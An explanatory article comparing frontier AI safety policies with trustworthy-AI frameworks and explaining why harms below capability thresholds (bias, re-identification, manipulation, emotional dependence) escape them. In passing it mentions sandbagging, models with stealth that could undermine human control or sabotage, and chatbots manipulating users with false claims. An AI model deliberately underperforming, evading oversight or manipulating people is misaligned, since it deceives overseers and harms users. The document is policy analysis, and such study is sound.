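# Harms below any dangerous-capability threshold in frontier safety policies

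## What frontier safety policies and trustworthy AI frameworks are

A frontier safety policy is a set of rules that an artificial intelligence (AI) developer writes and publishes for assessing and limiting severe risks from its most capable models, the general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. These policies focus on a few dangers, such as the possibility that a model might help someone build a biological weapon. A trustworthy AI framework is a guideline, standard or law that starts from a list of properties an AI system should have, such as fairness, privacy and transparency. Governments, standards bodies or panels of experts usually write these frameworks, which apply to systems such as a bank's credit-scoring program as well as to chatbots.

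Trustworthy AI frameworks and frontier safety policies cover different harms. A hiring tool that marks down applicants from one ethnic group fails on fairness under any trustworthy AI framework, but it creates no duties for the developer under most frontier safety policies. Those duties depend on a model reaching a described level of some dangerous ability, known as a capability threshold. Harm that triggers no capability threshold is called sub-threshold harm, whether it is trivial or serious.

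### The if-then structure of a frontier safety policy

In a frontier safety policy, a developer names a capability that would be dangerous if misused, tests its new models for it, and promises that if a model has it, the developer will add safeguards or hold back release until they are ready. These policies use capability as a proxy for risk because a developer can measure before release what a model could do for people who misuse it, but not how many people will try.

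The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a government-commissioned review of the evidence on advanced AI, gives a typical rule: if a model can meaningfully help novices create and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the developer will strengthen its security, control deployment more tightly and monitor use in real time.

METR, a research organization that tests AI models, compares twelve policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and reproduces OpenAI's thresholds for biology and chemistry. A model reaches the level "High" when it gives people with only basic training in a relevant field enough help to create a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI measures this help against what those people could have done with the tools available in 2021, so a model that only repeats what a search engine already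 offered does not count.

The next step is a capability evaluation, which tests the best performance the model can be made to give, because a badly prompted model would look safer than it is. When Anthropic evaluated its model Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it ran trials to measure how much novices benefited from access to the model. It also measured how far the model could automate acquiring a pathogen and how accurately it answered a public set of biology research questions.

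If a model reaches High, OpenAI commits not to deploy it until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. The next level, "Critical", covers a model that could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new agent, and it requires safeguards during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release the model. OpenAI judged that its research tool deep research, without safeguards, was close to giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies could not rule out that their new models had this ability, and released them with extra safeguards as a precaution.

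Developers may therefore still train or release a model that crosses a threshold. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, separates two decisions in *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). Developers first decide whether a model has reached an "enabling capability threshold", meaning that it could make extreme harm possible if released without additional protection. They then decide whether it meets an "acceptable training or deployment threshold", meaning that, with its safeguards in place, it is safe enough to train further or to release.

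The Forum considers frontier safety policies most useful for risks with four features: the model adds danger beyond existing tools, the damage would be severe and large in scale, a credible path leads to it, and it could come suddenly or be impossible to reverse. The Forum defines large in scale as severe harm to many people or economic damage in the tens of billions of dollars. It adds that many developers also have broader policies for other risks. This broader work includes baseline safety testing, the routine pre-release tests for ordinary harms that a developer runs outside its frontier safety policy. A harm that triggers no threshold may still show up in these tests.

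### From the first policies to the Seoul commitments

METR introduced the idea in 2023. Anthropic published the first policy, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September of that year, and OpenAI followed with a trial version of its Preparedness Framework a few months later. Between the two, on 27 October, the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) described the same structure under the name "responsible capability scaling", in which developers set thresholds beforehand, commit to specific measures at each, and prepare to pause if the measures are not in place. The government produced the document in preparation for the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November. Its idea of a threshold was broader than the one companies later adopted. Its example was a system that significantly increases the risk of cyberattacks or fraud. Cyberattacks became a standard entry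 in company policies, but fraud is not among the threats METR lists for the twelve policies it compared.

The structure spread at the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, where sixteen companies from countries including the United States, China and the United Arab Emirates signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*, they agreed not to develop or deploy AI systems whose risks they could not sufficiently mitigate. They also agreed to publish policies explaining how they would assess and limit severe risks. Four more companies joined later, and by December 2025 twelve had published a policy. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve. The most common threats were biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research itself.

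Lawmakers have since adopted this structure. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that includes their thresholds for identifying catastrophic risk. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI commits signatories to define risk tiers in terms of capabilities. Signatories may also include a model's propensities, meaning how often it behaves in a given way in use, as distinct from whether it can.

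### Trustworthy AI frameworks and their two best-known lists

In their declaration from the Bletchley Park summit, governments singled out safety risks at the frontier of AI and separately acknowledged effects on human rights, fairness, accountability and privacy. The International AI Safety Report 2026 (Bengio et al.) focuses on frontier risks and leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impact, which the 2025 edition had addressed. Trustworthy AI frameworks start from the declaration's second group of concerns, and the best-known European one was published four years before the first frontier safety policy.

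Its authors were the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, a panel of academics and representatives of business and civil society that advised the European Commission. In *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019) the group set out seven requirements:

- human agency and oversight: people can make their own informed decisions, and someone can step in and overrule the system;
- technical robustness and safety: the system works accurately, withstands attack and has a fallback when something goes wrong;
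- privacy and data governance: developers protect personal data and control its quality and who has access to it;
- transparency: people know that they are dealing with an AI system, and can trace and understand its decisions;
- diversity, non-discrimination and fairness: the system avoids unfair bias and is accessible to people of all ages and abilities;
- societal and environmental well-being: developers consider the effects on society, democracy and the natural world;
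- accountability: someone answers for the system, auditors can examine it, and people it harms can obtain redress.

The American counterpart comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's standards agency. It released NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) in January 2023, for voluntary use by organizations of any size and in any sector. One chapter, *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), defines seven characteristics of a trustworthy system:

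- valid and reliable: the system does what its intended use requires, and goes on doing so over time;
- safe: under defined conditions it does not endanger life, health, property or the environment;
- secure and resilient: it resists attack, and recovers or degrades gracefully after an unexpected event;
- accountable and transparent: the people who deal with it can get information about the system and its outputs, and someone answers for the results;
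- explainable and interpretable: users can learn how the system reached an output and what the output means for their purpose;
- privacy-enhanced: its design protects anonymity, confidentiality and people's control over facts about themselves;
- fair, with harmful bias managed: its makers and users deal with discrimination, whether it comes from the data, from institutions or from human judgment.

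The lists largely agree, but the European one has separate entries for human oversight and the good of society, and NIST's has one for explanation. In NIST's list, validity and reliability are the base for the other characteristics, and accountability and transparency relate to all of them.

Neither list sets a threshold that triggers a response when crossed. NIST expects the characteristics to conflict, for example when a technique that protects privacy makes a system less accurate, and leaves the organization to find a balance that suits the use. It also leaves the choice of metrics, and of the exact values that count as good enough, to human judgment. A capability evaluation examines a model, usually before anyone outside the company has used it, whereas NIST's framework covers a system in use, where the risk depends partly on who operates it, for what purpose and in what social setting.

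As of August 2026, NIST was still revising its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), according to a notice on the online text. The revision is partly meant to carry out the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which instructed the agency to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. NIST has also added to the framework without changing the list. It published a companion profile on generative AI in July 2024 and a concept note for another, on critical infrastructure such as power and water, in April 2026.

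### Three ways to fall below a threshold

A harm can fall below a capability threshold because the model is less capable than the threshold requires. Google DeepMind, for instance, includes harmful manipulation in its policy. Several developers use this term, with differing definitions, for the risk that someone uses a model to change beliefs or behavior in damaging ways. A threshold for this risk marks an ability that could lead to severe harm on a large scale. A chatbot that talks a small share of its users into an expensive loan harms those users but falls well short of the threshold. The policy does cover this type of harm, and a more persuasive successor could reach the threshold.

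Other harms have no capability thresholds. The threats in METR's comparison do not include loss of privacy, so a model could become far better at working out who wrote an anonymous post without approaching any threshold. Bias is nearly absent too. Cohere and NVIDIA name unlawful discrimination, but neither company's policy is among the nine in which METR found capability thresholds.

Harm can also be large in total even when each instance is too small to register. By early 2026, according to Bengio and colleagues, at least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week. Suppose that poor answers wasted an average of one dollar's worth of each person's money or time per week. That figure is invented, and it leaves out whatever the same people gain. The total would be 700 million × 52 × $1, or about $36 billion a year, which is within the range that the Frontier Model Forum gives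 for large-scale economic damage. Yet no single conversation would look like a severe event, and a test of a model's most dangerous abilities would not detect the harm.

"Below the threshold" describes the harm, not the model. A model that has crossed a biological-weapons threshold can still cause harm in all three of these ways. Crossing the threshold triggers safeguards against biological misuse. The developer protects the model against theft, blocks certain questions about pathogens and watches for people who keep asking them. The same model may also rank job applicants, advise borrowers and answer millions of everyday questions, and those safeguards don't make it fairer, more discreet or more accurate in that work.

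### Five classes of harm

Sub-threshold harms fall into five classes, which overlap. The examples here are illustrations, not reports of actual cases.

Bias is systematic unfairness in how a system treats different groups of people. For example, a model that scores job applications might give the same CV a lower score when the name on it suggests a different ethnic background. Privacy can be lost when personal data leaks, or when an AI system deduces facts that a person never disclosed. A model might deduce someone's employer and home town from a few years of posts written under a pseudonym.

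Moderately persuasive models can manipulate people, but only to a limited extent. For example, a shopping assistant might steer customers toward the product with the highest margin by falsely hinting that stock is low. Most customers would ignore the hint, but some would buy the product.

Other effects build up across society through many uses or decisions that may each be minor, which is called accumulative risk. For example, if most students in a country draft their essays with the same two or three models, each essay may improve while teachers see a narrower range of arguments. No individual student has been harmed, and only someone who compares many essays over several years would notice the change.

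The last class depends on the deployment context: the product and institution in which people use a model, who those users are, and their purpose. For example, suppose a model that summarizes documents occasionally drops a detail. This is a nuisance in the minutes of a staff meeting, but the same model, with the same error rate, may leave a patient's penicillin allergy out of a hospital discharge letter.

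## What the policies say about which harms count

A frontier safety policy's definition of the harms it covers determines whether the developer has any duty under it to address a biased hiring tool or a discharge letter that omits an allergy. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all define these harms narrowly and state that other company practices deal with the rest. They have disagreed about persuasion, which OpenAI removed from its policy in April 2025 and Google added to its own five months later.

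### OpenAI's definition of severe harm

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives the most exact definition of severe harm, which is the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI says that its other safety work covers many harms below this level, and that it set the bar high so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size. This version dates from 15 April 2025. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

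OpenAI's dollar threshold is roughly ten times the Frontier Model Forum's. OpenAI does not specify a period for counting the damage. The hypothetical loss of a dollar a week per user, about $36 billion a year, would fall below the threshold in any single year, but the cumulative total would pass $200 billion in the sixth year.

Size alone does not bring a risk into the framework. OpenAI reserves its closest attention for what it calls Tracked Categories, the capabilities that it tests for at each major release and prepares safeguards against. To qualify, a capability must create a risk that meets five criteria:

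- plausible: someone can trace a causal path from the capability to severe harm;
- measurable: tests of what a model can do closely track the potential for that harm;
- severe: a credible account of how the harm would come about ends in damage on the defined scale;
- net new: without frontier AI, existing tools (such as those of 2021) could not produce the outcome at that scale, at that cost or in the hands of that kind of actor;
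- instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or no feasible measure could put it right.

Three areas meet the criteria in the April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. OpenAI keeps a second list, the Research Categories, for capabilities that don't meet the criteria but might still contribute to severe harm. It includes help with nuclear weapons and sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance in a test. Bias, privacy and emotional dependence are on neither list.

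### Three ordinary harms under the five criteria

OpenAI has not published an assessment of these harms against its criteria. The entries in the table are based on the published wording of those criteria, and OpenAI might judge some of the harms differently.

| Harm | Plausible | Measurable | Severe | Net new | Instantaneous or irremediable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased hiring | Yes, if losses are added up | No, because bias is not an ability | Only in total | No | No |
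| Re-identification of anonymous users | Yes | Yes | Only in extreme cases | Probably | Yes |
| Emotional dependence | Disputed | No | Only in total | Partly | Mostly no |

Suppose thousands of employers use the same model to rank applicants, and it scores people from one ethnic group slightly lower. If two million people each lost $10,000 a year in wages as a result, they would lose $20 billion a year in total, or $200 billion over a decade. These figures are invented, and the total is open to dispute because much of the lost pay would go to the people hired instead, so the economy would lose less than the rejected applicants did.

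Biased hiring most clearly fails OpenAI's criteria because it is not new. Employers discriminated long before 2021, in person and with older software. The harm also builds up over years of separate decisions, during which an auditor can detect it, the employer can change the tool and a court can award compensation. Less obviously, biased hiring also fails the measurability criterion. An auditor can test for bias by changing the name on a CV and comparing the scores, but this measures propensity, and OpenAI's criterion calls for tests of capability. A model can become more biased without becoming more capable. OpenAI does consider propensity elsewhere in the framework, where its definition of sandbagging covers both the ability and the tendency to underperform.

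Re-identification comes much closer to qualifying. Researchers can measure the ability directly by giving a model pseudonymous posts whose authors they already know. Skilled investigators could do this work in 2021, but only slowly and at some expense, and under OpenAI's wording a large enough fall in cost counts as new. Once a name is public, no one can make it private again. Re-identification usually fails on severity, since most victims would face harassment, embarrassment or the loss of a job. But if a government used a model to unmask thousands of dissidents and then imprisoned or killed them, re-identification might meet all five criteria.

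Emotional dependence is the hardest to classify. If one in every 100,000 users of a chatbot came to grave harm after growing dependent on it and withdrawing from other people, 7,000 of 700 million users would be harmed, enough to meet OpenAI's definition. This rate is also invented, and a real one would be difficult to establish because researchers would have to show that the chatbot caused the harm, and not the loneliness that led people to it.

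The measurability criterion would exclude emotional dependence even if researchers settled the question of cause. Dependence develops over weeks as a particular person uses a product, and it may hinge on features such as memory or a chosen personality, so a pre-release test of the model's best performance would not measure it well. Dependence would usually fail the last criterion too. A suicide is irreversible, but the harm would accumulate gradually, giving the company time to change the product.

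Lowering the thresholds for deaths and dollars would therefore probably bring in re-identification. It would still exclude biased hiring, because that is an old problem, and emotional dependence, because a capability evaluation is the wrong tool for finding it.

### Google's rule for models that reach no level

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, published on 17 April 2026) deems a model's risk acceptable for further development and release if the model reaches none of the framework's Critical Capability Levels. Each level is the minimum set of abilities that a model would need to cause severe harm in a given way. Google's stated reason is that a model below every level should lack the abilities needed to contribute substantially to significant or severe harm.

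Google states at the outset that the framework covers severe risks and that the company's other responsibility practices address other risks. It also notes that other reviews may lead to stricter safeguards than the framework calls for. A model with a strong racial bias could therefore have an acceptable level of risk under this rule and still fail a fairness review elsewhere in the company.

Version 3.1 also added a Tracked Capability Level below the critical level, for significant risks that may appear earlier. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, a model is at the critical level if its help to people with low to medium resources adds expected harm on a severe scale. It is at the tracked level if that help creates a material risk of attacks with "significant but not severe" harm. Google assesses the risk that remains after safeguards at both levels, but requires a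 safety case, a structured argument that the model is safe to deploy, only at the critical level.

Google has set tracked levels in two areas, these weapons and misalignment. A model reaches the misalignment level when it has enough stealth and awareness of its own situation that Google cannot rule out that it will undermine human control. Cyberattacks and harmful manipulation have only critical levels, although Google may add tracked levels for more risks. For now, a model that is moderately good at manipulating people and reaches no level in any other area counts as acceptable under the framework, however many people use it.

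Google also focuses on the harm a model adds. For misuse, it compares the model with a world without generative AI. In judging whether the remaining risk is acceptable, it may also consider whether another company's public model has the same abilities and weaker safeguards. OpenAI may similarly relax its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without them. To do so, it must announce the change, keep its own protections stronger than the other developer's, and judge that overall risk will not meaningfully rise.

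This way of counting works well for a weapon recipe that is already available elsewhere, because one more copy adds little danger. It works less well for everyday harms. If every leading chatbot gives women slightly worse career advice, each company can correctly say that its own product adds little to the problem, but the women who use these products still get worse advice.

### Anthropic's usage threshold and two policies that name discrimination

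Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since 8 July, uses "catastrophic risk" to refer generally to the most severe potential harms, such as threats to human existence or the fundamental destabilization of global systems. The definition sets no minimum number of deaths or dollar value of damage. In a single sentence on other harms, Anthropic writes that catastrophic risks "are not the only risks we consider important" and that its Usage Policy and societal impacts research address other concerns.

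A usage policy governs what customers do with a model. It can forbid landlords from screening tenants by ethnicity, but it helps less when the model is biased and the landlord doesn't know. Research can uncover that bias, but having a research program doesn't commit a developer to act on the findings.

Anthropic's thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and the automation of research in fields such as weapons development and AI. The company revises the policy often, and its public version history (Anthropic, 2026) includes a complete rewrite in February 2026. The changes to individual thresholds described there concern weapons and automated research.

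Anthropic's current threshold for misaligned AI is unusual because it depends partly on how a system is deployed. Listed under the heading "Capability or usage threshold", it applies to systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets, as well as some capacity for independent action and subterfuge. Anthropic uses this form only for sabotage that could raise the odds of a later global catastrophe, but a developer could in principle write a similar threshold for a model that many hospitals use to summarize patient records.

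NVIDIA's and Cohere's policies name unlawful discrimination, so they cover biased hiring, unlike the policies of the three larger developers. Including a harm without a capability threshold lets a policy cover bias, which is not an ability, but it also leaves the developer without a defined point at which it must act.

### Persuasion in and out of the policies

Persuasion is the clearest case of a risk whose status has changed, because OpenAI's framework has at different times included and excluded it. The trial version, published in December 2023, listed persuasion as one of four tracked areas, alongside cybersecurity, weapons and model autonomy. OpenAI planned to build evaluations for these areas and report the level of risk before and after safeguards. It also undertook not to release any model that presented more than a "medium" risk, according to Fortune (2025). On paper, OpenAI could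 not have released a model with a higher persuasion risk until safeguards reduced that risk to medium or below.

OpenAI removed the persuasion category in April 2025, in the first revision of its framework. By then some of its recent models had reached "medium" in that category, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). In the same revision, OpenAI also dropped the "low" and "medium" ratings, on the grounds that they had played no part in how it carried out the framework.

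OpenAI gave two reasons for the removal. The framework concerns risks that meet its definition of severe harm, and persuasion does not fit the criteria for inclusion. Many of the problems with persuasion also need solutions "at a systemic or societal level". OpenAI listed what it would do instead:

- prohibit the use of its products to manipulate political views, through the Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave;
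- forbid the use of its tools for political campaigning or lobbying;
- investigate misuse, including influence operations, which are covert campaigns to sway public opinion;
- support technical standards and state laws that help people trace where AI-generated content came from.

OpenAI did not specify which of the five criteria persuasion fails. The last is a likely candidate, since opinions usually change slowly and people can answer propaganda with better information. OpenAI also did not explain why persuasion could not become a Research Category. It moved nuclear weapons to that list in the same revision, after concluding that nobody can fully study them outside classified settings.

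A threshold applies before release, whereas the replacement bans on campaigning depend on OpenAI catching people who break them afterwards. The bans also don't cover a chatbot that pressures a lonely customer into keeping a subscription. In OpenAI's favor, influence operations depend heavily on who uses a model and for what purpose, which monitoring can reveal but a test before release cannot.

By contrast, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced a third version of Google's policy in September 2025 with more risk domains, including harmful manipulation. Microsoft's February 2026 framework also covers manipulation.

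In the April 2026 text, Google says a model reaches the critical level if it can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behavior in high-stakes contexts over the course of their interactions with it, and if this could reasonably result in additional expected harm on a severe scale. Google calls the level exploratory and warns that it may change substantially.

Most commercial manipulation would not meet several parts of this definition. A shopping assistant that falsely claims a product is running out gets a few customers to spend a few more dollars, in a setting where little is at stake. Google also classifies harmful manipulation as a misuse risk, which it defines as the risk of threat actors using a model's critical capabilities to cause harm. No threat actor is involved when a chatbot fosters dependence because its training rewarded long conversations.

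Google recommends a comparatively modest level of security for models that reach this threshold, partly because the harm would come more slowly and society could defend itself. Under OpenAI's criteria, slow and reversible harm is a reason to leave a risk out, whereas Google uses similar considerations only to decide how strong the safeguards should be.

Manipulation returned to OpenAI's published policies on 28 May 2026 in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. The framework lists it as one of four systemic risks, along with cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, and defines it as risk from the strategic distortion of human behavior, including influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns against democratic processes. OpenAI describes three tiers of capability for each of the other risks but none for manipulation. It explains that its approach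 is still exploratory and that monitoring after release may suit these risks better than evaluation beforehand.

The risk is therefore included again, but no level of persuasiveness in a model can trigger it. Experiments are needed to determine how persuasive current models are and whether a capability level would cover the harm they do.

### How law shapes the boundary

OpenAI wrote the new document to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. In the announcement, OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as still "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. The company therefore has two published lists of risks, and manipulation is on the one it wrote for regulators.

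Developers that sign the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must always assess the same four risks that appear in OpenAI's document: weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. They must also search for other systemic risks and consider a longer list of examples, including risks to privacy, non-discrimination, public mental health and democratic processes. A developer can conclude that none of these examples qualifies, because a systemic risk under EU law must come from the most advanced capabilities and have large-scale effects. Under its own framework, Google also considers a wide range of risks and continues to look for new ones, but so far it has settled on four domains, which do not include privacy or discrimination.

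Under California's Senate Bill 53, as OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework restates it, a risk is catastrophic if a model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in property damage or losses, "arising from a single incident". The statute itself counts serious injuries as well as deaths. The dollar threshold in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is at least a hundred times higher. A chemical attack that killed 60 people would meet the California test, but the deaths alone would fall far short of OpenAI's definition of severe harm.

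For harms that build up, the words "single incident" matter more than the lower figures. The hypothetical $200 billion in lost wages comes from millions of hiring decisions by thousands of employers, and no single decision causes $1 billion in losses. The 7,000 people harmed through dependence on a chatbot are harmed in different places and at different times. Both totals are large enough for the Preparedness Framework's definition of severe harm, which has no single-incident condition, but neither meets California's test. OpenAI has some room to include harms that build up, because it presents the single incident as one example of systemic risk, not as the whole definition.

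Companies and lawmakers have influenced each other. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organization GovAI, describes company policies as a foundation for California's law, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. The laws then prompted new company documents, such as OpenAI's. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning rather than adopting a statutory definition, and it deals with legal thresholds in separate compliance documents. Its Responsible Scaling Policy therefore does not specify which harms Anthropic must assess by law.

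### What companies do

A policy states what a company has promised, but its practice can differ. Anthropic disclosed some examples in October 2024, after reviewing its first year under its policy. It had completed one round of evaluations three days late, and some of its tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's best performance. The company judged that these lapses posed minimal risk.

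A written threshold at least lets outsiders compare a company's later conduct with what it promised. OpenAI's framework calls for a halt to further development if a model reaches the "Critical" level for cyberattacks, until the company has specified adequate safeguards. In August 2026, OpenAI determined that an upcoming system, Astra, might have reached that level. According to Axios, the company told reporters that it had paused two weeks of training aimed at deployment, was keeping its largest planned training run of that type on hold, and had stopped many research projects related to Astra until they could meet a tougher security standard.

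Google's and Anthropic's frontier safety policies assign some harms to other teams. Google refers to its wider responsibility practices and Anthropic to its societal impacts research, but neither company specifies in that passage what finding about bias or dependence would delay a release. Readers therefore cannot tell from the wording whether the companies do a great deal of this work or very little.

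Even a detailed policy does not show who carries it out. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models, in July 2026. OpenAI says the team still exists, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). Readers cannot tell from the Preparedness Framework which account is right.

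## Why a capability threshold misses some harms in principle

Even a developer that kept every promise in its frontier safety policy would miss some harms, because a low score on a test of dangerous abilities supports only a narrow conclusion. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) says Google DeepMind reasons that if a model scores below a set level on tasks that require the abilities an attacker would need, severe misuse is implausible and the model needs no safeguards against it.

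This reasoning suits sudden disasters. Shah and colleagues define severe harm as "incidents consequential enough to significantly harm humanity", and a developer cannot wait for such an incident before deciding how to prevent it. The reasoning works less well for everyday harms because small losses add up, a model's abilities do not determine how it usually behaves, the damage depends on where people use the model, and some harms make later ones worse.

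### Small losses that add up

The total harm from a recurring fault is its rate per use, multiplied by the number of uses and the average loss per occurrence. Severe-harm thresholds mostly concern the worst single event, whose size is a poor guide to this total.

Suppose a chatbot gives advice that costs the user $50 in one of every 10,000 conversations, and people hold a billion conversations with it a day. The fault would cause 100,000 losses a day, worth $5 million, or about $1.8 billion a year. This harm would not meet California's test for catastrophic risk, which requires $1 billion in damage from a single incident, because each incident costs only $50. The rate and the loss are invented, but the volume is realistic. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) puts the use of deployed models at billions of queries a day.

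The example alone does not show that OpenAI's definition of severe harm excludes harms as large as those it covers. At $1.8 billion a year, the losses would take more than a century to reach $200 billion. A fault in one of every 100 conversations would cost about $180 billion a year, but testers and users would soon notice a fault that common. Aggregate harm is therefore most troubling when faults are rare enough to escape testing but common enough to cost a great deal in total.

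The total also leaves out benefits. If conversations saved users an average of one cent each, the savings would come to $10 million a day, twice the losses. A developer might reasonably release the model on those figures, although other people's savings would not repay anyone who had lost $50.

Finding such a fault before release is a sampling problem. If testers ran 1,000 realistic conversations, they would have about a 90% chance of seeing no fault at all. To rule out a rate of 1 in 10,000 with 95% confidence, they need enough clean trials that a model with that rate would produce such a run no more than 5% of the time:

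(1 − 1/10,000)^n ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≈ 30,000.

Drug safety researchers use a shortcut for this calculation, the "rule of three". If none of n patients in a trial has a given side effect, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its risk is 3/n. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, the rule also applies to subgroups, so testers who wanted the same assurance for each of ten age groups would need about 300,000 clean trials.

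Jones and colleagues report that evaluation sets typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries. Finding no faults in 1,000 queries rules out only fault rates above 3 in 1,000. In the chatbot example, a fault at that rate would cost about $55 billion a year.

A developer can run 30,000 automated conversations, but making them resemble what people really ask is harder. Recognizing the fault is harder still, because the user may lose the $50 weeks later and never mention it to the chatbot. Jones and colleagues partly address the shortage of trials by studying the queries most likely to produce rare behaviors, which lets them forecast those behaviors from small test sets. Their method still requires a clear description of the behavior to look for.

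### What a model can do and what it tends to do

Capability evaluations measure a model's best performance, so they can miss bias, which appears in its usual behavior. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a system that is very good at assigning staff to tasks but tends to favor one gender or age group. Its assignments will be consistently unfair or inefficient, even though it can find the best solution when those factors are absent.

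The researchers express the difference between capability and propensity mathematically. They begin with a standard model from educational testing, in which the chance of success at a task depends on ability θ and difficulty b:

P = σ(a(θ − b))

Here σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, and a sets how steeply it rises. More ability always improves the chance of success. With a propensity, a system can have too much or too little. A financial adviser, for example, can be too reckless or too timid. The formula for a propensity therefore multiplies two curves, one for each limit of an acceptable band:

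P = A · σ(a(θ − l)) · σ(a(u − θ))

In this formula, θ is the strength of the tendency, l and u are the lower and upper limits of the band, and A scales the result so that the chance of success is 1 in the middle of the band. The chance falls toward zero on either side of the band.

The width of the band depends on the task. In one of the researchers' examples, a system that prefers red must choose the pot that holds more money. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue one $101, even a slight preference for red leads to the wrong choice. If the blue pot holds $200, the system chooses correctly even with a much stronger preference. Similarly, a mild bias against older job applicants would rarely matter when one candidate is far better, but it could decide most of the close cases. A test whose questions have obvious answers would therefore miss this bias.

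Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tested their method on six families of language models, which they instructed to show more or less of four tendencies, including risk aversion and a willingness to make claims about things the model does not know. Propensity estimates from one set of tasks predicted behavior on held-out tasks, and propensity and capability together predicted results better than either did alone. The study supports the claim that propensities can be measured separately from capabilities. It does not show how biased ordinary models are, because the researchers induced the tendencies themselves and discrimination was not among them. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) extends the method to more tendencies and cites the EU's code of practice among its reasons for measuring them.

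A model's bias need not rise or fall with its ability. In one experiment, *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) found that the later stages of training, which turn a raw text predictor into a usable assistant, made models better at picking applicants by their qualifications but also 3.6% less likely to call back older ones. A weaker model could also be the more biased one. If it cannot make sense of a complicated work history, it may rely more on the applicant's name. A developer that ranked models by ability would then consider the weaker model safer, even though it was more biased.

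Capability is a better measure than propensity for deliberate misuse. An attacker supplies the bad intent and tries to get the model's best performance, so the model's usual behavior offers little protection. Capability also limits some sub-threshold harms, since a model that cannot infer someone's home town from a few posts cannot reveal it that way. The distinction between capability and propensity matters most for harms that require neither an attacker nor unusual skill, of which biased hiring is the clearest example.

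### Where people use the model

Some outputs are harmful only in certain contexts. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, use the example of phishing, in which a criminal emails someone a link to a page that steals passwords or installs malware. The email may only mention an urgent deadline and ask the recipient to click, as a real colleague's email might. The danger is in the web page, which is not part of the model's input, so a developer would have to stop the model from writing any emails to keep it from writing phishing emails.

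Their argument is mainly about misuse, and they expect it to apply less strongly to bias. They exempt material that is harmful however it is used, such as sexual images of children, and they think it makes sense to study models directly when people rely too heavily on flawed legal or medical advice. Cullen (2024) replies in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the product or the setting, and that blanket statements either way are unhelpful.

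Later events favor Cullen's more moderate position. Narayanan and Kapoor also argued that information about pathogens was already online and that getting it was not the hard part of making a biological weapon. A year later, several companies could not rule out that their new models would give novices meaningful help, and added safeguards. Testing the model alone turned out to be informative about weapons. It is less informative about summaries or advice, because the same text may be useful to one reader and dangerous to another.

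*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) points out that traditional safety engineers assess a system in its context of use, which for a self-driving car includes the road layout, the speed limit and the weather. The paper calls this "downstream" safety. Safety work on frontier AI is mostly "upstream", meaning it concerns what a model might do in general, such as evade human control or explain how to make a bomb.

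*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper, proposes three layers of evaluation that combine tests of a system with studies of its use and effects. For misinformation, testers would first measure how often a system makes false statements. They would then study whether people believe those statements, which depends on who the users are and how clearly the product labels its output. Finally, they would look for effects on public knowledge, which depend partly on whether a society has institutions that check facts. The first layer is broader than the tests in a frontier safety policy because it includes errors and stereotypes as well as dangerous abilities, but Weidinger and colleagues still call it "critical, but insufficient".

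The harm a model causes can depend heavily on where it is used. Suppose the document-summarizing model from the earlier example drops one important detail in every 1,000 documents. Over a million sets of meeting minutes, it would cause 1,000 small nuisances. Over a million hospital discharge letters, if one in 50 of the dropped details were a drug allergy, 20 patients would be at risk. A hospital could remove most of the danger without changing the model by having a pharmacist check each letter against the patient's record.

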